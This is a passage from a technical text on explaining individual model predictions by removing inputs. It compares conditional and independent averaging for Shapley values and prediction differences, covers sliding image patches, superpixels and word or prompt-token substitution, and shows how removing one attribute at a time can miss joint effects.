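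Shapley values with conditional averaging have no such guarantee. The two attributes can become known in either order. If A comes first, the prediction goes from 0.5 to 1, and learning B adds nothing. If B comes first, the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.95, because B = 1 makes A = 1 likely, and learning A adds the remaining 0.05. B's Shapley value is the average of 0 and 0.45, or 0.225, and A's is 0.275. B therefore gets almost as much credit as A, even though the model ignores B. With independent averaging, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.

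Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the extreme case, where A and B always agree and each gets 0.25. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) lets the rate of agreement vary and concludes that conditional averaging can mislead, especially when attributes are highly correlated. In both examples, B gets credit only when it is revealed before A. Prediction difference analysis never tests B with A unknown, because it removes B while keeping A in place.

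The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on US health survey records to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still gave it importance because it is correlated with the other attributes. Chen and colleagues suggest this could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers excluded. Prediction differences can't reveal this, because an excluded attribute scores zero however its values are weighted.

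### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to independent averaging is that it tests the model on unrealistic inputs. In the example, half of the altered inputs combine A = 0 with B = 1, a combination found in 2.5% of real cases. If A and B were always equal, no real case would have this combination, so the training data would not constrain the model's output for it.

Suppose they do always agree, and compare four models. All four give the same prediction for every real case, so no amount of real data could tell them apart. For an input where both attributes equal 1, the scores are:

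| Model's output | Independent: A | Independent: B | Conditional: A | Conditional: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A AND B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants to know how the program works will prefer the independent scores, because they distinguish the four formulas. But those differences come entirely from inputs that don't exist, which is a fair objection for anyone who cares only about the cases the program will be used on. The conditional scores are hardly informative either, since they are all zero even though the prediction of 1 is well above the average of 0.5 and something in the input must account for that.

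Ewald and colleagues give an example in which independent averaging looks worse. The model outputs x₁ − x₂, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, so the output is 0 for every real case. If both attributes average zero and the input has x₁ = x₂ = 2, independent averaging gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −2, even though neither attribute ever makes a difference to a real prediction. Conditional averaging gives both a score of 0. Ewald and colleagues use the model to show that shuffling an attribute can raise the average squared error, here from 1 to 3, even when the attribute is unrelated to the outcome.

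Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, object to this kind of shuffling because it makes the model extrapolate, or predict outside the range of its training data. They conclude in their subtitle that measuring importance "requires at least one more model". Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, agree and propose replacements for the shuffling, including a conditional version. Both papers concern importance over a whole dataset, but independent averaging for a single prediction produces the same kind of altered input.

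How much harm this does depends on the model. A linear model continues in a straight line beyond its data, so its behaviour there is at least predictable, but a neural network or a large collection of trees may predict almost anything there.

### Estimating the conditional distribution

Conditional averaging avoids most improbable inputs, but it needs a second model to estimate which values are probable. For prediction difference analysis, this model has to estimate each attribute's distribution given all the others. That is difficult because few training cases, if any, will match the input on all the other attributes. Shapley values also require distributions for many groups of missing attributes, which takes much more work.

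*Nearest neighbours.* The simplest remedy is to accept near matches and draw replacements from the training cases most similar to the input. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use a smoother version. They compute a distance D between the input and each training case on the known attributes, allowing for their scales and correlations, and give the case a weight of

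exp(−D² / 2σ²)

The analyst chooses σ or has a program choose it. A small σ puts most of the weight on a few very similar cases, which makes the average noisy. A larger σ brings in cases less like the input, and as σ grows without limit, the method becomes independent averaging. Aas and colleagues found that the method worked very well when they conditioned on only a few attributes, but worse than a Gaussian model when they conditioned on more. In their larger experiments, they used it to condition on at most three. Prediction difference analysis conditions on all attributes but one, which on most tables is more than three.

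Another option is to assume that the attributes follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their averages, variances and correlations then determine the whole distribution, and the conditional distribution has a simple formula. For two attributes with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, if one equals b, the replacements for the other come from a bell curve with mean ρb and variance 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.9 and b = 2, the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation 0.44, so few replacements are below 1. With more attributes, the mean is the prediction of a linear regression on all the others. For skewed attributes such as income, Aas and colleagues use a *Gaussian copula*. They convert each attribute to a bell curve using the ranks of its values, draw the replacements on that scale, and convert them back.

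A generative neural network can learn the joint distribution without assuming its shape and then produce replacement values. Chen and colleagues list an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, among the published options. Images need a model of this kind because a normal distribution doesn't describe well how a pixel depends on its neighbours. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained to make predictions on new tables, so the analyst might not need to build a separate estimator for each dataset.

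The best estimator depends on the data. Aas and colleagues compared several in simulations with three attributes, where they could compute the true conditional Shapley values. The Gaussian estimator was generally best when the attributes were Gaussian, and the neighbour-based method did better when the data formed two separate clusters. With Gaussian attributes, all of their estimators came closer to the true values than independent averaging did once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

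Errors in the second model directly change the scores. If it estimates the agreement between A and B as 90% instead of 95%, A's score doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. Estimating the agreement by simple counting is also imprecise. Among 100 training cases, about 50 have B = 1, so the standard error of the conditional score is about 0.03, more than half the score. The independent score has a standard error of about 0.05, a tenth of its value of 0.5.

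Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, found a related problem when computing 95% confidence intervals for Shapley-based importance over a whole dataset. In simulations with 500 cases, the conditional intervals for two attributes with a correlation of 0.8 contained the true values in only 77% and 70% of runs, while the intervals for independent averaging did so in at least 90%. At a correlation of 0.9, more data did not solve the problem. Conditional averaging is therefore hardest to estimate when attributes are most strongly correlated, which is also when there is most reason to use it.

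### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Janzing and colleagues defend independent averaging with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's attributes from the values entered into the model. A person's age affects their income, but changing the age entry doesn't change the income entry. Only the entries cause the output. To measure their effect, an analyst should therefore fix the remaining entries and let the removed one vary as it does in the population, regardless of the other entries' values. This requires no knowledge of causes outside the computer. In theory, SHAP, a widely used program for Shapley values, uses conditional averaging, but its code used independent averaging as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and that efforts to replace it with something closer to the theory were a mistake.

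Aas and colleagues, who made one of those efforts, want the best estimate of the model's output for someone when only some of the attributes are known. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. If a crew member's sex were missing from the Titanic's records, a sensible reader would assume a man. Independent averaging would instead treat the missing entry as female one time in five, because it ignores the fact that the person was crew.

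Both groups support their positions with simulations, but each measures error against its own definition of the correct answer. For a linear model, Janzing and colleagues take the true contribution to be the coefficient times the attribute's distance from its overall average, which is what independent averaging is meant to compute. Aas and colleagues measure the distance from the true conditional Shapley values. The simulations therefore show how accurately each program computes its chosen quantity, but they can't show which definition is right.

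Chen and colleagues argue that neither choice is better in general, and they try to show this with two applications. In the first, they trained a model on records from a lending site to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's attributes by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their population averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the independent ranking than with the conditional one. But the test favours independent averaging by design, because the model was linear in the log odds, so setting an attribute to its average changes the output by exactly that attribute's independent score. The test still supports the claim that independent scores describe what happens when someone changes one entry and leaves the rest alone.

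In the other application, Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only some of a group of correlated genes. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent Shapley values, because conditional averaging also gives credit to correlated genes that the model left out. They also found that independent averaging can be used with an Elastic Net, a similar model that spreads its coefficients, and therefore the credit, over correlated genes.

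This argument for conditional averaging does not apply to prediction difference analysis. A gene with a coefficient of zero gets a prediction difference of zero under either method, so conditional averaging can't raise the scores of genes that the Lasso dropped. It would only lower the scores of the genes that the Lasso kept, in proportion to how well the other genes predict them. A conditional prediction difference describes what an attribute adds to a particular model once all the other attributes are known, so "true to the data" is a misleading label for it.

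By 2026, researchers had still not agreed on whether to use conditional or independent averaging. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard in the field. In the same month, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, pointed out that the most common software packages use the independent one. Gnasso, who works on conditional estimation, writes that the question is not settled and that the two methods measure different things. In one of his simulations, the model is 2x₁ + x₃, and the unused x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The importance of x₂ is 1.28 with conditional averaging and exactly 0 with independent averaging. The 1.28 is an average of two cases, because x₂ can account for 2.56 of the variation in the output when x₁ is unknown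 and none when x₁ is known.

Users may find independent averaging easier to follow. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods in high-stakes settings, asked analysts to rate explanations from several of these methods. The analysts found the explanations clearest when the method drew each missing attribute separately from its overall distribution, although this method also produces more impossible inputs. When only one attribute is missing, this method is the same as independent averaging.

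### How much the choice changes the scores

Sejong Oh compares the two kinds of sampling in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, using random forests and 20 inputs from each of six datasets. One of the quantities he computes is the prediction difference. His conditional sampler draws replacements from the 20, 50 or 200 training cases nearest to the input, measuring distance only on the two attributes most strongly correlated with the removed one. The table gives Kendall's τ between the conditional and independent rankings of the attributes, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

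| Dataset | 20 neighbours | 50 neighbours | 200 neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical insurance | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Diabetes | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Bike rentals | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Census income | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Wine quality | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| California housing | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.47 means the two methods put about 73% of attribute pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.82 means about 91%. The overlap between the two methods' top three attributes ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The largest changes were in strongly correlated attributes, such as latitude and longitude in the housing data and the acidity measurements in the wine data. Agreement generally rises with the number of neighbours, as expected, because using every training case would amount to independent averaging. These figures may therefore understate the difference that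 a stricter conditional sampler would make.

Oh also tested which sampler was better at finding a pair of attributes that act jointly. He generated data from x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, with x₁ and x₃ strongly correlated, and trained several models on it. Conditional sampling ranked the true pair, x₃ and x₄, first in 79% of cases for a random forest and 84% for gradient-boosted trees. Independent sampling was more accurate. Conditional sampling made no mistakes when Oh applied it to the formula itself instead of a trained model.

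This is some evidence for independent averaging when the aim is to learn how a model combines its inputs. It is weaker evidence about conditional averaging in general, because a sampler that matches cases on two attributes is a crude estimator. Oh keeps independent sampling as the default and recommends reporting results from both methods when attributes are strongly correlated.

### Which weights for which purpose

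Independent averaging suits an engineer who wants to know which attributes a model uses, or an auditor who suspects that it relies on one it shouldn't. Conditional averaging could hide that reliance. For example, a model might use a person's ethnicity, but ethnicity would get a low conditional score if address and surname predicted it well. But before trusting an independent score, it helps to look at some of the altered inputs. If many of them are impossible, the score may mostly reflect how the model behaves on inputs it will never receive.

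Conditional averaging is the better choice for measuring what an attribute adds to the others. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to know whether a biomarker is needed for the best possible prediction when the other measurements are available. A low conditional score suggests that the model's output for this patient would have been much the same without the biomarker. Conditional averaging is also right when a value is actually missing and someone has to make the best prediction without it.

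Some cases call for an intermediate method, such as the *relative feature importance* that Ewald and colleagues discuss, which conditions on a set of attributes the analyst chooses. With weights of this kind, an analyst could rule out impossible combinations, such as a three-year-old with a spouse, without lowering an attribute's score for every looser correlation in the data. The second model is also easier to estimate because it conditions on fewer attributes.

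Neither method can answer questions about changes in a person's life. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses a different set of weights for these questions. Using these weights requires at least a rough causal order, such as age and sex first, then income and savings, then credit.

When it is practical to compute both scores, comparing them is useful. In the example with A and B, a score of 0.5 under independent averaging and 0.05 under conditional averaging means that the model depends heavily on A and that B is enough to guess A's value for this input.

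## Removing patches of an image or words of a text

In a table, the attributes are the columns, and each column usually means something to the person reading the scores. Images and texts don't come divided into such parts. An image is a grid of pixels, and a text is a string of *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a language model takes as input. An analyst must therefore decide how large a piece to remove before choosing replacement values.

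### Why single pixels are poor units

A single pixel carries little information and usually has nearly the same colour as its neighbours, so conditional averaging would replace it with almost the same value. Its score would then be small however much the network uses that part of the picture. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect on AlexNet, an early deep network for images, but could make little sense of the pattern of positive and negative scores. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, the highest-scoring single pixels lie along the outlines of objects. This fits conditional averaging, since a pixel on an edge is harder to predict from its neighbours than one on a plain surface.

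The researchers removed square patches of adjacent pixels. Removing every possible set of pixels would have been ideal, but an image has far too many.

### The sliding-patch algorithm

The 2017 algorithm needs a classifier, an image of n × n pixels, a class c, an inner patch size k, a larger outer patch size l, a number of samples S, and a probability model for patches of l × l pixels. It runs as follows:

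1. Run the classifier on the image and note the probability of c. Set up a running total and a count for every pixel, all starting at zero.
2. Place a k × k window in one corner of the image and an l × l window around it, as nearly centred as the edge of the image allows.
3. Draw new contents for the inner window from the probability model, given the pixels that lie between the two windows. Paste them into a copy of the image and run the classifier on it.
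4. Repeat step 3 until there are S predictions, and average them. The average estimates the probability of c with the patch unknown.
5. Compute the patch's weight of evidence from the original prediction and this average.
6. Add this number to the total of every pixel in the inner window, and add one to each of their counts.
7. Move both windows along by one pixel and repeat steps 2 to 6 until the inner window has been everywhere.
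8. Divide each pixel's total by its count.

The result is a map the size of the image. Zintgraf and colleagues colour it red where the pixels are evidence for the class and blue where they are evidence against it.

Step 3 is practical because it assumes that a pixel depends mostly on nearby pixels and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image, so one model of small patches can serve for every position. The researchers used a multivariate Gaussian distribution as the model, and for the 2016 version they estimated its averages and correlations from about 25,000 patches of ImageNet photographs. With k = 10 and l = 14, the known pixels form a frame two pixels wide, and the model predicts the 300 colour values inside the frame from the frame's own 288. For independent averaging, the researchers pasted in the patch from the same position in other photographs.

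Step 8 averages over many overlapping patches. With k = 10, a pixel well inside the image belongs to 100 patches, and with ten samples per patch its score is based on 1,000 altered images. A pixel in the corner belongs to only one patch, so its score is much noisier. The averaging also blurs the map. Suppose only one pixel matters, and every patch covering it scores 1 bit. That pixel then scores 1 bit, but a pixel five columns to the right shares half its patches and scores 0.5 bits, although it has no effect on the network's output.

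### Experiments on photographs

Zintgraf and colleagues applied the algorithm to AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the 16-layer VGG network, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They usually used k = 10, l = 14 and ten samples.

The researchers first compared conditional with independent averaging on images of an ostrich and a saxophone that GoogLeNet had classified correctly. The conditional maps concentrated more closely on the object. The independent maps gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their surroundings, especially in the saxophone image. The researchers used conditional averaging from then on.

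A map that fits the object closely isn't necessarily more accurate, because a network may well rely on the background. In a photograph of a balloon, AlexNet seemed to depend more on the sky than the other two networks did. Conditional averaging should give clear sky a low score, because a patch of it is easy to predict from the surrounding pixels. Either AlexNet was very sensitive to small changes in the sky, or it reacted to flaws in the patches of sky that the Gaussian model generated. Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to improve the results.

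Other maps suggested how a network tells similar classes apart. VGG relied heavily on the basket to recognise a balloon, and its second choice was "parachute". The researchers presumed that the network had learned to distinguish a balloon from a parachute by its square basket, as opposed to a person. When GoogLeNet recognised a cockatoo, the bird's face was evidence for that class and parts of its body were evidence against it. The network's second choice was "white wolf", which the body probably supported.

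For units inside GoogLeNet, the researchers used the activation difference and averaged the results over each *feature map*, a grid of units that apply the same filter at different positions. Maps in the first layer responded to simple patterns such as edges. In a middle layer, one map responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. Few maps in the last layer with feature maps responded to any one picture, which suggests that they are highly specialised.

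### What a larger patch captures

Larger patches gave smoother maps with clearer signs, until the maps became too blurred to be useful. Zintgraf and colleagues found k = 10 a good compromise for ImageNet. They also noticed that maps for larger patches were not just averages of those for smaller ones. One reason is that a patch's score includes the joint effects of its pixels, which removing them one by one can miss.

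Removing a patch captures joint effects only among the pixels it contains. Suppose a network recognises an animal by either of two bright spots, each one pixel in size, so that removing only one changes nothing. If the spots are side by side, most patches that cover one also cover the other, and those patches score highly. If the spots are seven columns apart, only three in ten of the patches that cover one also cover the other, so each spot gets 30% of the full score. If they are ten or more columns apart, no patch covers both, and both spots score zero.

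### Brain scans

In the 2017 paper, Zintgraf and colleagues also tested the method on brain scans from 100 patients with HIV and 70 healthy people. The scans measured a property of brain tissue that is sensitive to microscopic damage, and each contained 902,629 *voxels*, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. They trained a logistic regression on twelve slices of each scan, using only 70 of the patients so that the groups were equal in size. It classified 69.3% of cases correctly in cross-validation, compared with about 50% for guessing.

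With k = 3 and l = 7, the maps showed different patterns for patients and healthy people, and varied from person to person. Neuroscientists usually plotted the classifier's weights, which gives the same picture for everyone, and the researchers found those plots noisier. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so the prediction differences vary between patients only because the gaps between the voxels' actual and expected values vary.

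A doctor could find it useful to know where the tissue in a brain scan differs from what its surroundings would suggest, but a classifier that is wrong in three cases out of ten does not identify the disease reliably. Zintgraf and colleagues did not claim the results were medically valid, and wrote that clinical use would require a better classifier.

### The cost of sliding a patch

A window of width k fits into a row of n pixels at n − k + 1 positions. The same is true of each column, so the image has (n − k + 1)² patches, and the algorithm takes

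S(n − k + 1)²

runs of the classifier, plus one for the original image. For n = 224, k = 10 and S = 10, this is 10 × 215² = 462,250 runs. Larger patches hardly reduce the number, which is still 420,250 with k = 20. Moving the window five pixels at a time reduces it to 18,490, but the map becomes coarser.

Zintgraf and colleagues reported the method's running times for one image on a graphics processor. Jindong Gu and Volker Tresp later timed it on a Tesla K80 graphics processor in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, which proposes a faster alternative that starts from a single visible patch.

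| Network | Zintgraf and colleagues | Gu and Tresp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 20 minutes | 21 minutes |
| GoogLeNet | 30 minutes | not timed |
| VGG (16 layers) | 70 minutes | 87 minutes |
| DenseNet | not timed | 61 minutes |
| ResNet | not timed | 97 minutes |
| Inception v3 | not timed | 185 minutes |

Gu and Tresp needed more than six hours to run the analysis on AlexNet without a graphics processor. The 2016 version used 20 samples per patch and took between half an hour and five hours. Newer processors are much faster, but the analysis still requires the same number of runs of the network, and many newer networks take longer per run.

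### Superpixels

A *superpixel* is an irregular region of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, which a segmentation program finds automatically. Removing superpixels instead of squares takes much less computation, and the regions tend to follow the outlines of objects. Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, divided each image into 2 regions, then into 4, 8, 16 and 32, and removed each region once. They averaged the five resulting maps because they did not know the size of the important object in advance. The method runs the network 63 times per image, once for the original and once for each of the 62 regions. With GoogLeNet, this took about five seconds.

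In one photograph of two dogs, the network gave "Samoyed" a probability of 70.63%. When the photograph was divided into 16 superpixels, each dog happened to be a single superpixel. Removing the Samoyed lowered the probability to 0.01%, while removing the other dog or the grass had little effect.

Part of the saving comes from using only one replacement per region. Seo and colleagues fill the region with random colours close to the most common colour along the edges of the image, assuming that the edges show background. This is closer to occlusion than to averaging. It also makes the background more likely to score low, since filling grass with the colour of grass changes little. It should work badly for close-ups in which the object reaches the edges. The method also sets negative scores to zero, so its maps can't show evidence against a class.

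### Replacing a word with plausible substitutes

The simplest way to remove a word from a text is to delete it or replace it with a meaningless token. Either can leave a sentence unlike any in the model's training data. In 2020, two groups proposed averaging over substitute words instead.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example of a film-review classifier that assigns the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 89.0%. The comma is therefore worth 2.5 bits on the weight-of-evidence scale, although it doesn't describe the film.

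Their method takes its replacement distribution from BERT, a language model trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. BERT gives a probability to every token that could fill the gap. The method runs the classifier on the sentence with each substitute and averages the predictions, weighted by BERT's probabilities. In the example, replacing the comma with "a", which has a probability of 0.9%, leaves the prediction at 97.7%. Replacing it with "not" lowers the prediction to 45.7%, but "not" has a probability of only 0.2%. If all the other substitutes left the prediction at 97.9%, the comma would score just 0.07 bits.

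BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so computing the full average for one word takes a run of the classifier for each token. Kim and colleagues leave out substitutes with a probability below 0.00001 and rescale the rest. This reduced the average number of runs to 791 per word, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. A threshold of 0.001 needed only 33 runs and still gave a correlation of 0.993. Always using the 100 most probable substitutes gave a lower correlation, 0.982, because some positions in a sentence allow many more words than others.

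Words that human annotators marked as neutral received an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding. This is good evidence that padding inflates the scores of unimportant words, though a classifier can rely on a word that people consider neutral.

A word's score also depends on which words are substituted for it. In a negative review that called a film a bit disappointing, "bit" counted against the negative class because substitutes such as "very" would have made the sentence harsher. Training BERT further on film reviews lowered the score of "film" in one sentence from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. The film-trained model presumably more often filled the gap with the same word or a synonym, which barely changes the prediction.

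Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, also use BERT, but draw 100 substitutes at random for each word and compare plain probabilities. They point out that deletion can mislead more for one class than for another. If a classifier treats ungrammatical sentences as negative, deleting almost any word from a positive review will lower the prediction, while deleting words from a negative review will change nothing.

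Their example is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." Only their method gave "forced" a high score. When "warm", "nice" or "beautiful" replaced "forced", the classifier was more than 99.9% certain that the review was positive, even though the review still called the film thoroughly condescending. With "cold" or "old", the classifier stayed certain that the review was negative. An average hides this variation, so Harbecke and Alt also report the standard deviation of the predictions, which measures how much the prediction depends on the word at that position.

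Across three language tasks, the correlation between Harbecke and Alt's scores and those from deletion was at most 0.60, and only 0.25 for the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The scores therefore depend heavily on the removal method, though these correlations don't show which method is right. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that BERT sometimes produces ungrammatical sentences, or grammatical ones that make no sense for the task. They also suspect that single words matter little in longer texts.

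Kim and colleagues extend their method to pairs of words, including words that are far apart. With both words hidden, BERT gives probabilities for the words that could fill one gap. Once that gap is filled, it gives probabilities for the other. This captures joint effects, such as that of "not" and "good", but only for the pairs the analyst chooses to test.

### Removing parts of a prompt

A language model that writes text can supply its own replacement distribution. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this to score each token of a prompt by its effect on the response. Such models predict only the next token, so they don't directly give the probability of a token in the middle of a prompt. Bayes' rule supplies it. The weight of a substitute t is proportional to

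p(t | earlier tokens) × p(later prompt tokens | earlier tokens and t)

The score is the log-probability of the original response given the full prompt, minus the log of its average probability over all substitutes. This is the information difference of the 2008 method, applied to a whole response. It takes a lot of computation because the average covers the entire vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens even for GPT-2, the smallest of the eight models in the study.

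One of the study's seven short prompts began with the word "Passage", gave a fact about the Cassini space probe and asked for the probe's launch year. A small Llama model gave a muddled answer that included the correct year. The model splits "Passage" into two tokens, "Pass" and "age". The score for "age" was negative, meaning that other tokens in its place would have made the muddled answer more probable. One of the model's preferred substitutes was "entence", so the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", and the model gave a coherent answer. The nonsense label "Passentence" produced the same answer. Shilpika and colleagues suggest that the "Passage" format was rare in the model's training data.

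They also explain that most tokens with scores near zero were already determined by the rest of the prompt and so added no information. In older models such as GPT-2, however, many tokens with scores near zero were hard to predict from the rest of the prompt but still had no effect on the response.

For longer prompts, researchers usually delete whole sentences or paragraphs, a procedure called *leave-one-out*. The remaining text is still grammatical, which removes one of the main objections to deletion. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to language models that choose among fixed answers. They deleted each sentence, table row or heading in turn and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer fell. To avoid repeating this for every new question, they trained a linear model to predict the scores from the language model's *attention weights*,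 which govern how much it draws on each part of the text.

They tested both methods on 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. The trained predictor ranked a marked passage first more often than leave-one-out did for 20 of the 24 models. On the models they timed, leave-one-out was 33 to 36 times slower, roughly as expected for documents averaging 37 parts. The two methods did about equally well when removing a single part could change the prediction substantially. Leave-one-out did worse when the document repeated its evidence or when the model could answer without the document.

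This tests whether a method finds evidence for the correct answer, which Cheng and colleagues distinguish from finding what influenced the model. If a model can answer correctly without the document and doesn't use it, a score of zero for every sentence accurately describes its behaviour but counts as a failure in this test.

When a model writes a free response, the usual score for a part of the prompt is how much the log-probability of that response falls when the part is removed. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses such scores to separate what a model took from the prompt from what it learned in training. It sets negative scores to zero, converts the rest to shares of their total, and counts each part with at least an average share as support from the prompt. However, at least one part must reach the average whenever a score is positive. If removing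 each of three parts lowered the log-probability by 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001, the first would have a 60% share and count as support, although the prompt had almost no effect. The shares are therefore useful only alongside the original scores.

Leave-one-out takes one run for every token in a long prompt. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of runs can depend on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt. Their algorithm lets the model ignore a token partly as well as completely, and estimates the effects of all the deletions at once from random combinations of small changes. The guarantee requires the more complicated joint effects to shrink quickly, a condition they call stability. In a test with twelve paragraphs, only one of which held the answer, they measured that paragraph's effect directly and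 found the expected shrinkage among the others. They describe the test as a proof of concept and note that simply deleting the twelve paragraphs might have been faster.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the result of a removal without performing it. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and checked whether removing it changed the answer of the model Qwen3-8B. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the outcome exactly in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model given the same training. Without training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right in 8.9% of cases and rarely predicted that the hint would matter. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, include a similar task, in which a model must say which part of a prompt would affect its output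 most if removed. Across all their tasks, current models did better than simple guessing rules but made systematic mistakes. Such predictions still need checking against actual removals.

Removing a sentence, like removing an image patch, measures the joint effects of the words within it, but not its joint effects with sentences elsewhere in the prompt. If a condition is in one paragraph and its exception is in another, an analyst must remove both together to measure their joint effect. ContextCite, a method that *SelfCite* (2025) uses to choose citations, deletes random sets of sentences, so the analyst doesn't have to pick the pairs. It then fits a simpler model to the results, with one weight per sentence, so the final scores don't show which sentences acted together.

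## Why removing one attribute at a time misses some joint effects

Two passages in a prompt can matter together even though deleting either one changes nothing. The same thing can happen with only four yes-or-no attributes, as in the rule from the earlier worked example:

C = A₁ AND (A₂ = A₃)

Suppose again that the model has learned the rule perfectly and that each attribute is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the others are. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0), A₁ is 0 and A₂ differs from A₃, and either fact alone is enough for the model to give class 1 a probability of 0. Changing only A₁ leaves A₂ and A₃ unequal, and changing only A₂ or only A₃ leaves A₁ at 0, so the output stays at 0 in each case. A₄ never affects the output. All four attributes therefore score zero, although the model uses three of them.

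Removing A₁ and A₂ together leaves A₃ at 1, and one of the four equally likely pairs of replacement values, A₁ = 1 with A₂ = 1, satisfies the rule. The average probability of class 1 rises to 0.25, so the joint score for A₁ and A₂ is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Removing A₁ and A₃ gives the same score. Removing A₂ and A₃ still gives a score of zero, because A₁ = 0 rules out class 1 by itself.

The 16 possible inputs fall into four groups of four:

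| Input | Output | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A₁ = 1, A₂ = A₃ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A₁ = 1, A₂ ≠ A₃ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A₁ = 0, A₂ = A₃ | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A₁ = 0, A₂ ≠ A₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input in which every attribute is 0 belongs to the third row, where only A₁ gets a nonzero score. A₄ is correctly scored 0 because the model doesn't use it, but a reader can't tell from a single explanation whether an attribute with a score of 0 is unused. Comparing explanations of many inputs helps in this case, because A₁, A₂ and A₃ each get a nonzero score for half of the inputs.

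### When an attribute scores zero

An attribute's probability difference is zero whenever the average of f over its values, with the other attributes fixed at their values in x, equals f(x). This can happen in two different ways.

The outputs may differ between replacement values, but the differences cancel in the average. In the earlier linear credit model, an applicant with exactly the average income gets an income score of zero under independent averaging, because the higher replacement incomes offset the lower ones. This cancellation does not involve the other attributes. An analyst can detect it without extra runs by looking at the spread of the outputs as well as their average.

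A score can also be zero because every replacement value with nonzero weight gives the same output. All the zeros in the Boolean table arise this way. Cancellation is impossible there, since an average of probabilities can equal 0 or 1 only if they all equal that value. The constant output may mean that the model doesn't use the attribute at all, as with A₄, or only that the attribute has no effect while the others keep their present values. The analyst can tell which only by changing other attributes as well.

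### Substitution, gating and joint necessity

Two attributes are enough to show how one attribute can hide the effect of another.

| First | Second | First OR second | First AND second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both values are again equally likely and independent, the scores are:

| Expression | Output | First removed | Second removed | Sum of the two | Both removed |
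| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 OR 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 AND 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 AND 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 AND 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

In 1 OR 1, either 1 is enough to make the output 1, so removing only one of them changes nothing. This effect, called *substitution*, also occurs in 0 AND 0, where either 0 is enough to make the output 0. The input (0, 0, 1, 0) has the same form, with "A₂ equals A₃" as the second condition.

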